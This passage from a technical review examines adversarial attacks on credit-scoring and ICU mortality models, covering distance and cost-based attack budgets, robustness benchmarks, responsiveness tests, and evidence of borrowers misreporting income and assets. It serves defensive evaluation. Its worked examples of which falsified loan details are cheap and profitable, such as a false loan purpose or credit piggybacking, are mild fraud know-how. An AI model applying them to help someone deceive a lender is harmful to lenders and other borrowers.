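The deviation is about 1.0 for the first attack and about 4.5 for the second. The usual outlier cut-off for two features at the 5% level is 2.45, so only the second attack counts as an outlier.

Deviation reflects what a doctor would notice better than L2 does, but it captures only linear relationships. The formula also measures the change from the original record, so it can show that a change is unusual but not that the resulting record is. Measuring from the centre of the data instead would give high scores to the sickest patients, who are outliers even without an attack.

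Counting changed features suits credit better, because every false entry is something an applicant has to remember or document. Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, limit both the number of features changed and the L2 distance:

‖*x′* − *x*‖<sub>0</sub> ≤ *δ*<sub>0</sub> and ‖*x′* − *x*‖<sub>2</sub> ≤ *δ*<sub>2</sub>

Hashemi and Fathi, who worked at Borealis AI and the Royal Bank of Canada, use a genetic search that replaces a feature's value with another from the same column of the training data, so each new value is one that some real person had. Two such values may still conflict, and they add a later step to deal with this. They mainly wanted to explain decisions to applicants, and the altered record that a robustness test treats as an attack is advice to an honest applicant. In one example, they tell somebody with a credit score of 700 that an income of $85,000 and five years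 of credit history would have given a score of 780.

Counting changed columns can also mislead. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan makes one decision, but the instalment and the loan-to-income ratio change with it, so counting decisions would be fairer. A change to one column can still be large. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed", after which the lender would be right to refuse the loan.

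Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's standard deviation *s<sub>i</sub>* instead of its range. If incomes have a standard deviation of $60,000, misreporting income by $5,000 counts as 0.08, compared with 0.005 when dividing by the range. Extreme incomes also increase the standard deviation, but usually less than they increase the range.

### What comparisons of these measures found

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests five gradient attacks on four models and 11 datasets, and measures the results by L2 distance, deviation, sparsity and sensitivity. None of the datasets concerns loan default or intensive care, and the attacks come from image research and ignore domain constraints. But the benchmark scales numerical features from 0 to 1, so its distances can be compared with the LCLD budget. The ranges below cover all four models.

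| Dataset | Attacks | L2 distance | Altered records that are outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | C&W | 0.00–0.13 | 14–34% |
| Adult | DeepFool | 0.30–0.41 | 20–46% |
| Adult | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.64–4.42 | about 100% |
| Higgs (particle collisions) | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.19–0.25 | 100% in most cases |

In the Higgs results, every average L2 distance is at most half the LCLD budget, yet in most cases all the altered records are outliers. A small L2 distance is therefore weak evidence that a record looks normal.

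C&W and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, generally stayed closer to the original than the other three attacks. But C&W's average distances seem to include attacks that did nothing. Against logistic regression on the phoneme dataset, C&W changed no features, so its average distance was zero, which He et al. describe as exceptional proximity. An attack that changes nothing will always look imperceptible, so a fair comparison would average only over attacks that succeeded.

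*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) applied the same four measures to five datasets, including one on German credit applicants and one on diabetes. It left out two leading attacks designed for tables because they didn't meet its selection criteria. TabAttackBench doesn't run any attack designed for tables either, so neither comparison shows how natural the records from CAA, the strongest attack on LCLD, would look.

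### Costs and gains

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that a distance is the wrong limit for tables. A fraudster who switches from an Android phone to an iPhone doesn't care whether the change is perceptible. He cares what it costs and what he gets for it. They add up the cost of changing each feature and subtract the total from the gain:

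*c*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x′<sub>i</sub>*)

*u*(*x′*) = *g*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *c* is the cost, *g* the gain from a successful attack and *u* the profit, or utility. A cost-bounded attacker makes any change that works and costs no more than a fixed budget. A utility-bounded attacker attacks only if the profit is at least *τ*. Costs can differ by direction, so raising an income can be expensive while lowering it is free.

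For Home Credit, a dataset of about 300,000 home-loan applicants, Kireev and colleagues assume these costs:

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Email field, or the day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Income | $1 for each extra $1 |
| Phone number | $10 |
| Documents that can change temporarily, such as car ownership | $100 |
| Forged documents or a permanent change of status, such as a fake diploma | $1,000 |
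| One round of credit piggybacking | $10,000 |

In credit piggybacking, an applicant pays somebody with a good credit history to share an account. The researchers assume that each round moves a score *x* between 0 and 1 halfway to the maximum. Raising it to *x′* therefore takes log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *x*)/(1 − *x′*)) rounds. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.75 takes one round and costs the same as raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large.

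Kireev and colleagues call these scenarios hypothetical. The phone price comes from illegal online markets, but the figures for diplomas and piggybacking are examples.

### A successful attack that loses money

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who wants to borrow $10,000 over three years at 12%, and another lender would charge her 20%. Her monthly payment would be $371.64 instead of $332.14, so the cheaper loan would save her about $1,422 over the 36 months. Suppose also that any one of the four changes in the table would get her approved for the cheaper loan, and that the Home Credit costs apply to them. Those costs don't cover a change of loan purpose, so the table lists it as taking almost no effort.

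| Change | L2 distance | Cost | Profit if she repays | Profit if she keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different loan purpose | 1.41 | $0.10 | $1,422 | $10,000 |
| Fake diploma | 1.41 | $1,000 | $422 | $9,000 |
| Income raised from $48,000 to $53,000 | 0.005 | $5,000 | −$3,578 | $5,000 |
| Credit score raised from 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | $10,000 | −$8,578 | $0 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 would exclude the two changes that are profitable for a borrower who means to repay, and would count as attacks only the last two, which lose that borrower money.

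The gain matters as much as the cost, as the last column shows. An applicant who doesn't plan to repay the loan gains the whole $10,000, so forging proof of a higher income becomes worthwhile. The cost also depends on whether the lender checks incomes. If it never does, writing $53,000 on the form costs nothing, and the change is profitable for everybody. The lender can raise the cost by asking for payslips, without changing the model.

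Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss due to detection from the applicant's expected saving. If the lender detects 30% of fake diplomas, the expected saving falls to 0.7 × $1,422, or $995. That is less than the diploma costs, even before any penalty for fraud.

### Experiments with costs

Kireev and colleagues tested attacks on Home Credit, on about 600,000 card and online payments, and on 3,400 Twitter accounts. Their attack needs only the model's scores. At each step, it changes the feature that moves the score furthest per dollar, and it stops when the decision flips or the budget runs out. On the payments data, it did nearly as well as a slower search that always finds the cheapest attack. The median successful attack cost no more than the cheapest possible one, but the average cost 1.8 times as much, and a few cost over 100 times as much.

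The average attack on an undefended TabNet earned $125 on the payments data, and nearly every record in the test set could be turned into a successful attack. On Home Credit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. That figure is a poor guide to lending fraud in practice because the researchers count the entire loan as gain. The largest cost budget was $10,000, at most 2.5% of the average profit, so the assumed costs hardly affect it.

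The researchers also tried the bluntest defence, which is to blank out every feature the attacker can change.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home Credit | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For the Twitter accounts, this removes the threat with almost no loss of accuracy. On Home Credit, it removes most of the model's advantage over guessing, which would be about 50% accurate, because the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features.

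They then compared two kinds of adversarial training. Cost-bounded training assumes the same attack budget for every applicant. Utility-bounded training gives each record its own budget:

*ε*(*x*) = max(0, *g*(*x*) − *τ*)

With *τ* at $400,000, the model is trained against changes that cost up to $200,000 for a $600,000 application, but against none for a $300,000 application. This focuses the training on loans where a mistake would be expensive.

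Cost-bounded training worked when the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. Against attackers who wanted a minimum profit, it gave little protection on Home Credit, and at some settings it increased their profit. Utility-bounded training did better against such attackers at the same accuracy. Even with *τ* at $1 million, it lowered attack success on Home Credit by 40% without reducing accuracy.

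These defences assume that attackers can't change how much they gain, but a loan applicant chooses how much to ask for. When Kireev and colleagues let attackers change the amount in the payments data, utility-bounded training still helped, though stricter settings no longer reliably made the model more robust. Kireev and colleagues also treat all features as independent, so their attacks could break rules like the instalment formula. The LCLD experiments enforce such rules but leave out costs, and a realistic credit test would need to include both rules and costs.

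### The case for a simple distance

An advantage of L2 distance is that anyone can compute it from a public table, without knowing what a fake diploma costs this year. Two research groups that use the same L2 budget can also compare attacks directly. A cost model needs estimates that the defender may get badly wrong, which Kireev and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Attackers with $1,000 to spend made high profits against a model they had trained to resist attackers with $10.

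They reply that choosing *ε* also takes domain knowledge, and that the defender doesn't need exact costs. A lower bound is enough, since a model that resists an attacker who pays $500 for a diploma also resists one who pays $1,000. Values of *ε* are also less comparable across datasets than they look. A budget of 0.5 means something different for a loan amount with a fixed maximum than for an income column with a single millionaire.

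L2 distance is good enough for comparing attack algorithms on one dataset, but not for deciding whether a lender is at risk, because it can treat an expensive change as small and place a free one outside the attack budget. A lender that has a set of successful L2 attacks could start by estimating what each would cost the applicant and counting how many cost less than the loan is worth to that applicant. That count would miss cheap attacks outside the L2 budget, such as a false loan purpose, so the lender should search for those separately.

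### Errors and human reviewers

In a hospital, most altered readings come from mistakes, so the probability of an error matters more than its cost. The same additive formula works if errors are independent and each has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Setting *c<sub>i</sub>* = −log *p<sub>i</sub>* then makes the total cost the negative logarithm of the probability that all the errors happen together. Two errors that each occur in one record in 1,000 occur together in one record in a million. An attack that shifts 25 readings slightly is therefore far less likely than one that changes a single reading a lot, unless one fault, such as a badly calibrated pressure sensor, affects many readings at once.

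Some errors are also more likely than others because the data record daily minima and maxima. One false reading of 40 can lower a patient's minimum blood pressure to 40, but raising the minimum from 68 to 118 requires every reading below 118 to be wrong or missing. The WIDS attacks are designed to make dying patients look likely to survive, which will often mean raising minima or lowering maxima, so they may overstate how much a single faulty reading could change these patients' predictions.

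A reviewer normally sees only the altered record, so its distance from the original matters only if another document shows the true value. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that an income that doesn't fit the applicant's job or declared expenses can raise suspicion. A large false value that fits the rest of the file may therefore be less likely to raise suspicion than a small inconsistent one.

Researchers could test directly whether loan officers or clinicians can spot the changes by giving them pairs of records, one real and one altered, with the documents they normally use, and asking which is altered. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so with 200 independent pairs, accuracy above about 57% would be good evidence that they can. The bank in Luxembourg had its own staff check many of the altered overdraft requests, but a blind comparison would also show how often reviewers suspect genuine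 records.

### A four-part test of realism

A tester can treat a successful attack as realistic if it meets four conditions:

1. The record is possible. It satisfies the domain constraints, and the lender's or hospital's software has recalculated every feature that depends on a changed one.
2. The change is within the attacker's reach. The tester can name the action that would produce it, or, for an error, the fault.
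3. The change is worth the cost. The expected gain, after allowing for the risk of getting caught, exceeds the expense. For an error, the equivalent condition is that it happens often enough to matter.
4. The record is likely to pass review by the people and automatic checks that would see it before the decision takes effect.

The table applies the test to five changes to the same kind of loan, for a borrower who would save $1,422.

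| Change | Possible | Within reach | Worth the cost | Likely to pass review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan cut to $9,000 with the old instalment | No | – | – | – |
| Past bankruptcy removed | Yes | No | – | – |
| Credit score raised by piggybacking | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Income of $548,000 claimed without proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different loan purpose that fits the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

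Software can check the first condition for every record, and the third once someone has estimated the costs. Human reviewers are slow, so they should see only a sample of the records that pass the other three conditions. The attack also has to keep searching after its first success, because the applicant needs only one change that passes the test, and another change to the same application may pass if the first fails.

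## Stress tests on clinical records and mortality models

The WIDS attacks try to make a mortality model predict survival for a dying patient. The patient gains nothing from this error, whereas a loan applicant can gain thousands of dollars by fooling a credit model. The WIDS attacks therefore reveal little about what attackers are likely to do in a hospital, and are more useful there for identifying which readings must be accurate.

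### How clinical values go wrong

Deliberate tampering requires someone with access to the record and a reason to want a wrong prediction. A patient might want to look sicker to get a scarce treatment sooner, and a hospital may change its records to raise its bills. But both would usually make the patient look sicker, whereas the WIDS attacks make dying patients look healthier.

Ordinary errors, such as mistyped digits, are not intended to fool the model, so most of them probably leave its prediction unchanged.

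A missing or late test can mislead a model even if every recorded value is correct. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 110 mg/dL at 6 a.m. and falls to 40 by noon, but nobody repeats the test until 6 p.m. Software that carries the last value forward would give the model a glucose of 110 all afternoon.

A worst-case attack is a reasonable test for tampering. To test for ordinary errors, a hospital should instead add random errors to patient records, at the rates and sizes that occur on its wards, and count how many predictions change. To test for missing test results, it can delete real readings, let its software fill the gaps and score the patients again.

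### What a missed prediction of death could do

Hospitals use predictions of deterioration to prioritise care and allocate resources, as *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* describes. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* used the FDA-cleared electronic Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score to identify high-risk patients. If a wrong reading keeps a patient from being flagged as high-risk, it may take longer for a nurse to check on them and for a senior doctor to hear about them.

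Under the strongest WIDS attack, TabTransformer would flag only 41 of the roughly 90 deaths among 1,000 patients, instead of 68. The 27 additional misses would harm patients only if the wrong values occurred in practice, staff trusted the predictions over what they saw at the bedside and gave less care as a result, and that care could have helped. WIDS contains no information on any of these conditions. All the attacked records belong to patients who died despite the care they received, and an alarm might not have saved them.

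The harm from wrong values depends heavily on how often they occur, but robust accuracy counts a patient as misclassified if the attack finds even one harmful change, however unlikely. Suppose one record in 100 contains a serious error, and one in 20 of those errors would hide a patient the model would otherwise flag. With 68 correct flags per 1,000 stays, errors would hide about one dying patient in every 29,000 stays.

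Models also miss patients whose records are accurate. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* describes a patient whose predicted risk never rose above 18% in any model because the laboratory values didn't clearly show the decline. A hospital could compare such misses with those caused by wrong readings to see which problem to fix first.

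### Early attacks on hospital time series

WIDS summarises a patient's first day in one row, but many hospital models use a series of measurements. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) attacked a model of this kind to find entries that staff should double-check. The work used 37,559 series from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Each series covered 48 hours and 19 variables, of which six were vital signs and 13 were laboratory results. About 11% of the patients died.

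The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a series one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. It had an AUC of 0.909 and correctly predicted 81% of deaths, and 41% of its predictions of death were correct.

The attack looks for an altered record *X̃* that changes the prediction while altering few entries:

min<sub>*X̃*</sub> max{*Z*<sub>old</sub>(*X̃*) − *Z*<sub>new</sub>(*X̃*), −*κ*} + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> |*X̃<sub>ij</sub>* − *X<sub>ij</sub>*|

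*Z*<sub>old</sub> and *Z*<sub>new</sub> are the network's raw scores for the original prediction and the one the attacker wants. The first term falls as the new prediction's score rises relative to the old one's, and *κ* sets how large a lead the attacker wants. The second term adds *λ* for every unit of change. After each step, the attack resets very small changes to zero, so only the useful ones remain. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because many small ones could together indicate a different disease.

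The 2018 attack reversed the prediction for more than half of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive. It did so by changing 3% of the entries, each by less than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder. The WIDS experiments test only this harder change, which produces missed deaths rather than the false alarms in the 2018 result.

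In one example, lowering creatinine and sodium pushed the prediction towards death. Raising both pushed it towards survival in another. High creatinine usually indicates failing kidneys, so the model's response looks wrong in both cases. A clinician who saw this would have reason to distrust the model as well as recheck the laboratory result.

To rank measurements, Sun and colleagues multiply the largest change the attack made to each entry by the share of patients for whom it changed that entry. A high score may partly reflect how hard the prediction was to change, because harder predictions require larger changes to the entries. Creatinine scores 1.95 for attacks from death to survival, while the top score in the easier direction, from survival to death, is only 0.64, for sodium.

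Later attacks dealt with other kinds of records. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) considered patient histories recorded over time, which have many features and mostly empty entries. *MedAttacker* (2021) used a black-box attack, which needs only the model's outputs. It learned which visit and medical code to attack, then replaced the code with the substitute that changed the score most. It sometimes did better than an attack with full access to the model. *SurvAttack* (2024) extended black-box attacks to survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as death.

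*Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records* (2021) reports an average success rate of 97% for attacks on MIMIC-III mortality models that change fewer than 5% of the training records. These attacks threaten whoever collects the data, and their success rate can't be compared with evasion results such as those on WIDS.

### Recorded errors and the benchmark's budget

The 2018 attack can be compared roughly with the WIDS budget of 0.5. Each patient has 19 × 48 = 912 entries, and 3% of these is about 27. Sun and colleagues report an average change below 0.02. If that average covers only the changed entries, the L2 distance is at most √(0.15 × 27 × 0.02), or about 0.28, a little over half the WIDS budget. But Sun and colleagues removed outliers before scaling the data, so a scaled change of the same size probably alters a patient's readings less than it would in WIDS.

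A real laboratory error could change far more entries, because Sun and colleagues filled gaps with the average of the patient's other values. Suppose a patient has four sodium tests in 48 hours and one result is 8 mmol/L too high. The average rises by 2 mmol/L, and so do all 44 filled-in values. If sodium is scaled by a range of 20 mmol/L, this one error produces an L2 distance of 0.77. A test of measurement errors therefore has to alter the original result and rerun the data preparation, just as a credit test has to recalculate the instalment.

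Few of these studies measure error rates directly. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, used a language model to extract vital signs from hospital notes, then checked the results by hand and corrected the roughly 5% that were wrong. If each of the six vital signs had an independent 5% error rate, about 26% of patients would have at least one wrong value. The 5% figure applies to software that reads notes, not to nurses or laboratory machines.

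It also can't show whether a budget of 0.5 is realistic, because the budget limits the size of a change, while 5% is how often errors occur. If 5% of readings were off by 2 mmHg, the errors would be almost harmless, but if they were off by 50 mmHg, the model could miss many high-risk patients. A hospital would need to repeat or re-read a sample of measurements and record how often they differ and by how much.

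Other researchers add random noise instead. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) tests a mortality model on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. The model's AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.893 when the noise's standard deviation was a tenth of the data's, and to 0.825 when it was three tenths. The first drop is surprisingly large for noise that adds only 1% to the variance.

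Random noise and a worst-case attack can have the same L2 length but very different effects. Suppose each of the 186 WIDS features has a standard deviation of 15% of its range. Noise at three tenths of that would move each feature by about 0.045 of its range, for a total distance of 0.045 × √186, or about 0.61, which exceeds the WIDS budget of 0.5. But the noise points in a random direction, so it typically moves only 0.045 along the direction that lowers the score fastest. An attacker can move the full 0.5 in that direction, about 11 times as far.

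### Missing and delayed tests

A single missing reading can also use much of the budget. If the patient's lowest systolic pressure of 68 mmHg is missing and the software fills in a typical value of 105, the record moves by 37/120, or 0.31, on an assumed scale from 40 to 160 mmHg. The record now describes a stable patient, and no rule about minima and maxima would detect the error.

The method for filling in missing values matters most for patients with no test results. One common method uses the patient's latest value or, if there isn't one, a normal value, so an untested patient looks healthy. Developers can add a marker for each filled-in value so that the model can distinguish a normal result from a missing one.

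Such markers also reflect the staff's behaviour. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so whether a test was done can help predict death. But a model that relies on this may do worse in a hospital with different routines. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) deals with this problem and cites Tohyama's comparison of two American databases, in which features about the observation process were associated with larger differences between the databases. Changes in staffing or testing policy could have a similar effect within one hospital, even if every reading is correct.

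Two methods of filling in missing values can give the same AUC but lead to alarms for different patients. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) therefore compares methods by how well their alert lists agree. The effects may also differ between patient groups. In *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2024) examine both bias in how clinical measurements are documented and differences in model performance by race, sex and diagnosis.

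### Models that don't react when a patient gets worse

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested whether mortality models keep the same prediction when a patient's condition has changed completely. Evasion attacks find the opposite failure, in which a model changes its prediction when it should not.

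They trained models to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of data, using 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 30,681 from eICU, a database from many American hospitals. The models included logistic regression, an ordinary LSTM, a "channel-wise" LSTM that first processes each variable separately, a transformer, random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost.

The researchers made the test cases as follows:

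1. Choose a real patient who survived and whose readings were healthy.
2. Move one or more vital signs into a critically low or high range for the whole 48 hours, with small random variation from hour to hour.
3. Leave everything else unchanged.
4. Label the new record as a death and check whether the predicted risk crosses the model's alarm threshold.

This produced 176,525 cases. Another 970 varied the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale. For the last 12, the researchers followed the LSTM's gradient to make vital signs worsen gradually. Two doctors reviewed those 12 and six others, and the researchers labelled the rest using normal ranges from the medical literature.

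The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model raised an alarm. These models learned from MIMIC-III.

| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical throughout | 37.7 | 37.8 | 22.4 |
| Several vital signs critical throughout | 6.2 | 45.7 | 69.3 |
| One vital sign getting worse (9 cases) | 22 | 56 | 44 |
| Three vital signs getting worse (3 cases) | 67 | 100 | 0 |

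Pias and colleagues state in summary that the mortality models missed 66% of injuries. The averages by type of test are a little lower, at 63.5% when vital signs were critical throughout and 56% when they got worse.

When a patient's temperature fell below 34°C, the channel-wise LSTM raised the predicted risk to only 0.01–0.08, far below its threshold of 0.22. It gave one patient with a coma score of 10 a risk of 0.01, and another with a milder score of 12 a risk of 0.58. Logistic regression handled the coma scores well, but when all six vital signs were critically high, it gave every patient a lower risk than the healthy original. It had learned negative weights for 13 of its 17 variables, and a linear model can't raise the risk for both very low and very high readings of the same variable.

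The transformer was more responsive than the LSTM and predicted high risk for both low and high systolic pressure, but not for very slow breathing or high fever. XGBoost's predictions barely changed, although models of this type perform well on ordinary tests, including on WIDS. Giving deaths more weight in training, or adding synthetic death cases, helped very little.

### Are the test cases fair?

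The 66% figure is an uncertain measure of danger because many of the patients in the missed cases might have survived. A patient with one abnormal vital sign and otherwise healthy readings may have a real risk of death below 22%, so a model could correctly estimate his risk at 15% and still fail the test.

In the breast-cancer part of the study, Pias and colleagues labelled test patients with grade 2, 3 or 4 cancer as deaths within five years, but in their own data 81% of grade 3 patients and 79% of grade 4 patients survived. A model that predicted few deaths among high-grade patients was therefore often right. A fairer test is whether the predicted risk rises at all. The channel-wise LSTM passed this test in more than 90% of the cases with six critically high vital signs, and the ordinary LSTM in about two thirds.

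The test cases also lack the domain constraints that the WIDS attacks enforce. The researchers kept each vital sign within its recorded range, but a patient who barely breathes for 48 hours would not keep a healthy oxygen level. They also varied systolic and diastolic pressure separately, so some cases may have had diastolic pressure above systolic. Odd predictions for impossible patients are weak evidence of how a model behaves on real ones.

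Nearly all the cases with altered vital signs come from just five patients, so the test is less broad than the large number of cases suggests. The 12 gradual cases also favour the ordinary LSTM, because the researchers made them by following that model's gradient towards higher risk. It detected eight of the 12, while the other two models detected four each.

Logistic regression lowered the predicted risk when six vital signs became critical, which is an error whatever threshold is chosen. The study is good evidence that mortality models can get the direction of a change in risk wrong, but the share of real emergencies they would miss remains uncertain.

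### Newer tests of direction

Metamorphic testing, which can show whether a credit score improves after a missed payment, can also check mortality models. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes 12 rules for intensive care, based mostly on clinical guidelines. For example, the predicted risk of death shouldn't fall when lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, rises above 4 mmol/L. The rules allow a tolerance of 0.01.

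The pilot tested the rules on heart-disease records, with 61 test patients and models with AUCs from 0.849 to 0.900. Logistic regression lowered its predicted risk for 87% of the patients when a warning sign on the electrocardiogram got worse, and for 80% when cholesterol rose. The rules haven't yet been tested on intensive-care data.

These violations may come from reversed labels. Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of patients had heart disease, but in the original data 139 of the 303 patients (46%) had it. If their file marks healthy patients as the positive class, a falling score would be the right response to a worse test result. In their second experiment, they reversed the sign of blood pressure in the data and found that AUC changed by at most 0.007. They count the reversal as a fault that metamorphic testing detects, but a filter for impossible values caught it by rejecting every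 patient before the test could run.

A model that gives every patient the same risk passes every test that the risk "must not fall", because its prediction never changes. Hospitals therefore also need to test whether the risk rises enough.

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also measured the size of the response when they tested eight language models. They changed one vital sign or demographic detail at a time in 1,001 intensive-care notes from MIMIC-IV, which gave 166,731 altered notes. Because both very low and very high values can be dangerous, they scored each vital sign from −2 (very low) to +2 (very high) and expected the risk to rise as the score moved away from 0. The models differed substantially in how consistently and proportionally they responded, and ordinary performance measures didn't show these differences. Pias and colleagues suggest that language models could recognise obvious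 emergencies before another model makes its prediction, but given these results, a hospital would first have to test whether a language model can do this.

The Transplant Benefit Score, which the United Kingdom has used since 2018 to help match patients with donated livers, can also change its predictions in the wrong direction. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) used 1,000 patients without cancer to test whether their predicted survival could rise if they got cancer. It could for some patients, and the share depended on age. Among patients between 40 and 59, it was only 12%.

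### Too much and too little sensitivity

Training a model to ignore small changes may also make it ignore important ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the two failures. Let *O(x)* be the true answer for input *x*, *f(x)* the model's answer and *x\** an altered input within distance *ε*:

- Too much sensitivity: *f(x\*)* ≠ *f(x)*, although *O(x\*)* = *O(x)*.
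- Too little sensitivity: *f(x\*)* = *f(x)*, although *O(x\*)* ≠ *O(x)*.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on images of handwritten digits, where people can judge the true answer. One model provably kept the right answer for 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. The researchers altered images within that size until people saw a different digit. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by software and on only 12% of those altered by hand. More robust models disagreed with people more often.

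The same problem could arise in WIDS, where the budget allows an attack to raise a patient's lowest systolic pressure from 68 to 118, a distance of 0.42 on the assumed scale. Adversarial training with such changes could teach a model to give blood pressure too little weight, especially if the training also lowers survivors' pressure to 68 and keeps the label "survived".

Pias and colleagues warn about a related method, which limits how quickly a model's output can change:

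|*f(x)* − *f(x′)*| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x′*‖

Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 0.05 and *L* is 0.3. If his pressure falls from 118 to 68, the risk can rise by at most 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.126, to 0.176. If the alarm threshold is 0.22, this change alone can't trigger an alarm. Pias and colleagues based their warning on reasoning and didn't train such a model to test it.

The WIDS results are weak evidence for the opposite. Adversarial training lowered the AUC of TabTransformer and RLN by no more than 0.005, so both could still rank real patients by risk. But AUC may not reveal that a model reacts wrongly to a single vital sign, especially if other readings usually get worse at the same time.

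A test that rewards only stability has the opposite flaw, since a model that gave every patient the same output would get a perfect score. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) uses such a test on models that recommend treatment for sepsis. The test adds random noise to creatinine and gives a better score the less the recommendation changes. It leaves blood pressure alone because a good model should react to changes in it. Creatinine would be a poor choice for the same test on a mortality model, since kidney failure affects the risk of death.

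A hospital can reduce the conflict by setting a separate limit for each measurement, based on its usual error. If blood-pressure readings are normally within 5 mmHg of the true value, the model should give nearly the same risk at 68 and 73, but its estimate should still be able to change when the pressure falls from 118 to 68. Nobody has published responsiveness tests of the WIDS models before and after adversarial training. Such tests would show whether training at a distance of 0.5 has made the models respond too little to real changes.

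## Manipulation observed in lending and hospitals

The attacks on LCLD and WIDS find altered records that would fool a model, but they don't show whether anybody submits such records. Loan files, hospital bills and a field experiment in Kenya show that people do manipulate records in both lending and medicine, usually with much simpler changes than a search algorithm makes.

### False assets and incomes on mortgage applications

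If a lender favors applicants with at least $100,000 in savings, an applicant with $97,000 has a reason to overstate their savings. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, looked for evidence of this in residential mortgages. Significantly more borrowers reported assets just above a round number than just below it, a pattern unlikely to result from honest reporting. Borrowers who reported assets just above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, in a sample where 20% of borrowers did so on average. Among those with unverified assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

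This method detects misreporting in a group but can't identify who misreported. Suppose 1,000 borrowers report assets just below $100,000 and 1,300 report assets just above. About 300 of them have probably exaggerated, but nothing in the file shows which 300. The honest borrowers above the threshold also dilute the comparison, so the gap for those who lied is probably larger than 25 points. The method also misses a borrower who reports $97,000 in assets as $140,000, so it can't show how common false applications are.

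Garmaise's result supports one assumption behind the LCLD attacks, that a record labeled "default" should keep that label after it is altered. A false figure doesn't make the borrower safer, and willingness to give one may be a sign of trouble that isn't visible in the true figures.

Borrowers misreported incomes as well as assets. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida cite growing evidence that mortgage fraud, including false incomes and inflated appraisals, increased during the lending boom before the housing bust of 2007 to 2009. A lender could look for exaggerated incomes by comparing borrowers with the same job title. This could catch lies of any size, but it would also flag honest people with unusually high incomes and miss applicants who claim a better job to match the income. *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) links falsified information to low-documentation loans, using data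 on a major American mortgage bank's loans and their delinquencies from 2004 to 2008. Brokered loans became delinquent more often than the bank's own, but characteristics recorded in the loan files explained over three quarters of the difference. A model could therefore have accounted for most of the extra risk of brokered loans, whereas a false income is harmful because the model can't detect it.

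*Debtor income manipulation in consumer credit contracts* (Mikhed, Raina and colleagues, 2024) studies insolvent debtors, who may gain by understating their income if their required repayments depend on it. A rule that income can only be overstated would therefore suit a loan application but not a repayment plan.

### Unverified income at Lending Club

Lending Club's public data includes a field for whether the company checked a borrower's income. In Bank Innovation's *Nearly a third of Lending Club borrowers' income is not verified*, the figures for the first nine months of 2015 are:

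| Income status | Loans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not verified | about 82,000 | 29% |
| Source verified | about 126,000 | 43% |
| Verified | about 82,000 | 28% |

"Source verified" means that the company checked where the income came from, which is weaker than checking the amount.

Comparing how borrowers with verified and unverified incomes repaid is a misleading way to measure lying. Future Nexus' *No Mr. Lieber, P2P lending is not gambling* reports that, in an earlier set of loans at least a year old, the loss rate was 2.8% with verified income and 2.7% without. Renaud Laplanche, then Lending Club's chief executive, explained that the company skipped the check only for its very best borrowers. The verification field therefore partly records how risky the company already thought each borrower was. To learn how many people exaggerate their income, a lender would have to check a random sample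 of applicants, including those it trusts.

Rounded incomes are another hint of manipulation. Borrowers on peer-to-peer lending sites who state a round income default more often than those who state an exact one, yet they get lower interest rates and larger loans. Many people round honestly, so this isn't proof of fraud. But it is consistent with the concern that an attack which raises income while keeping the interest rate fixed understates what borrowers could achieve by exaggerating their income.

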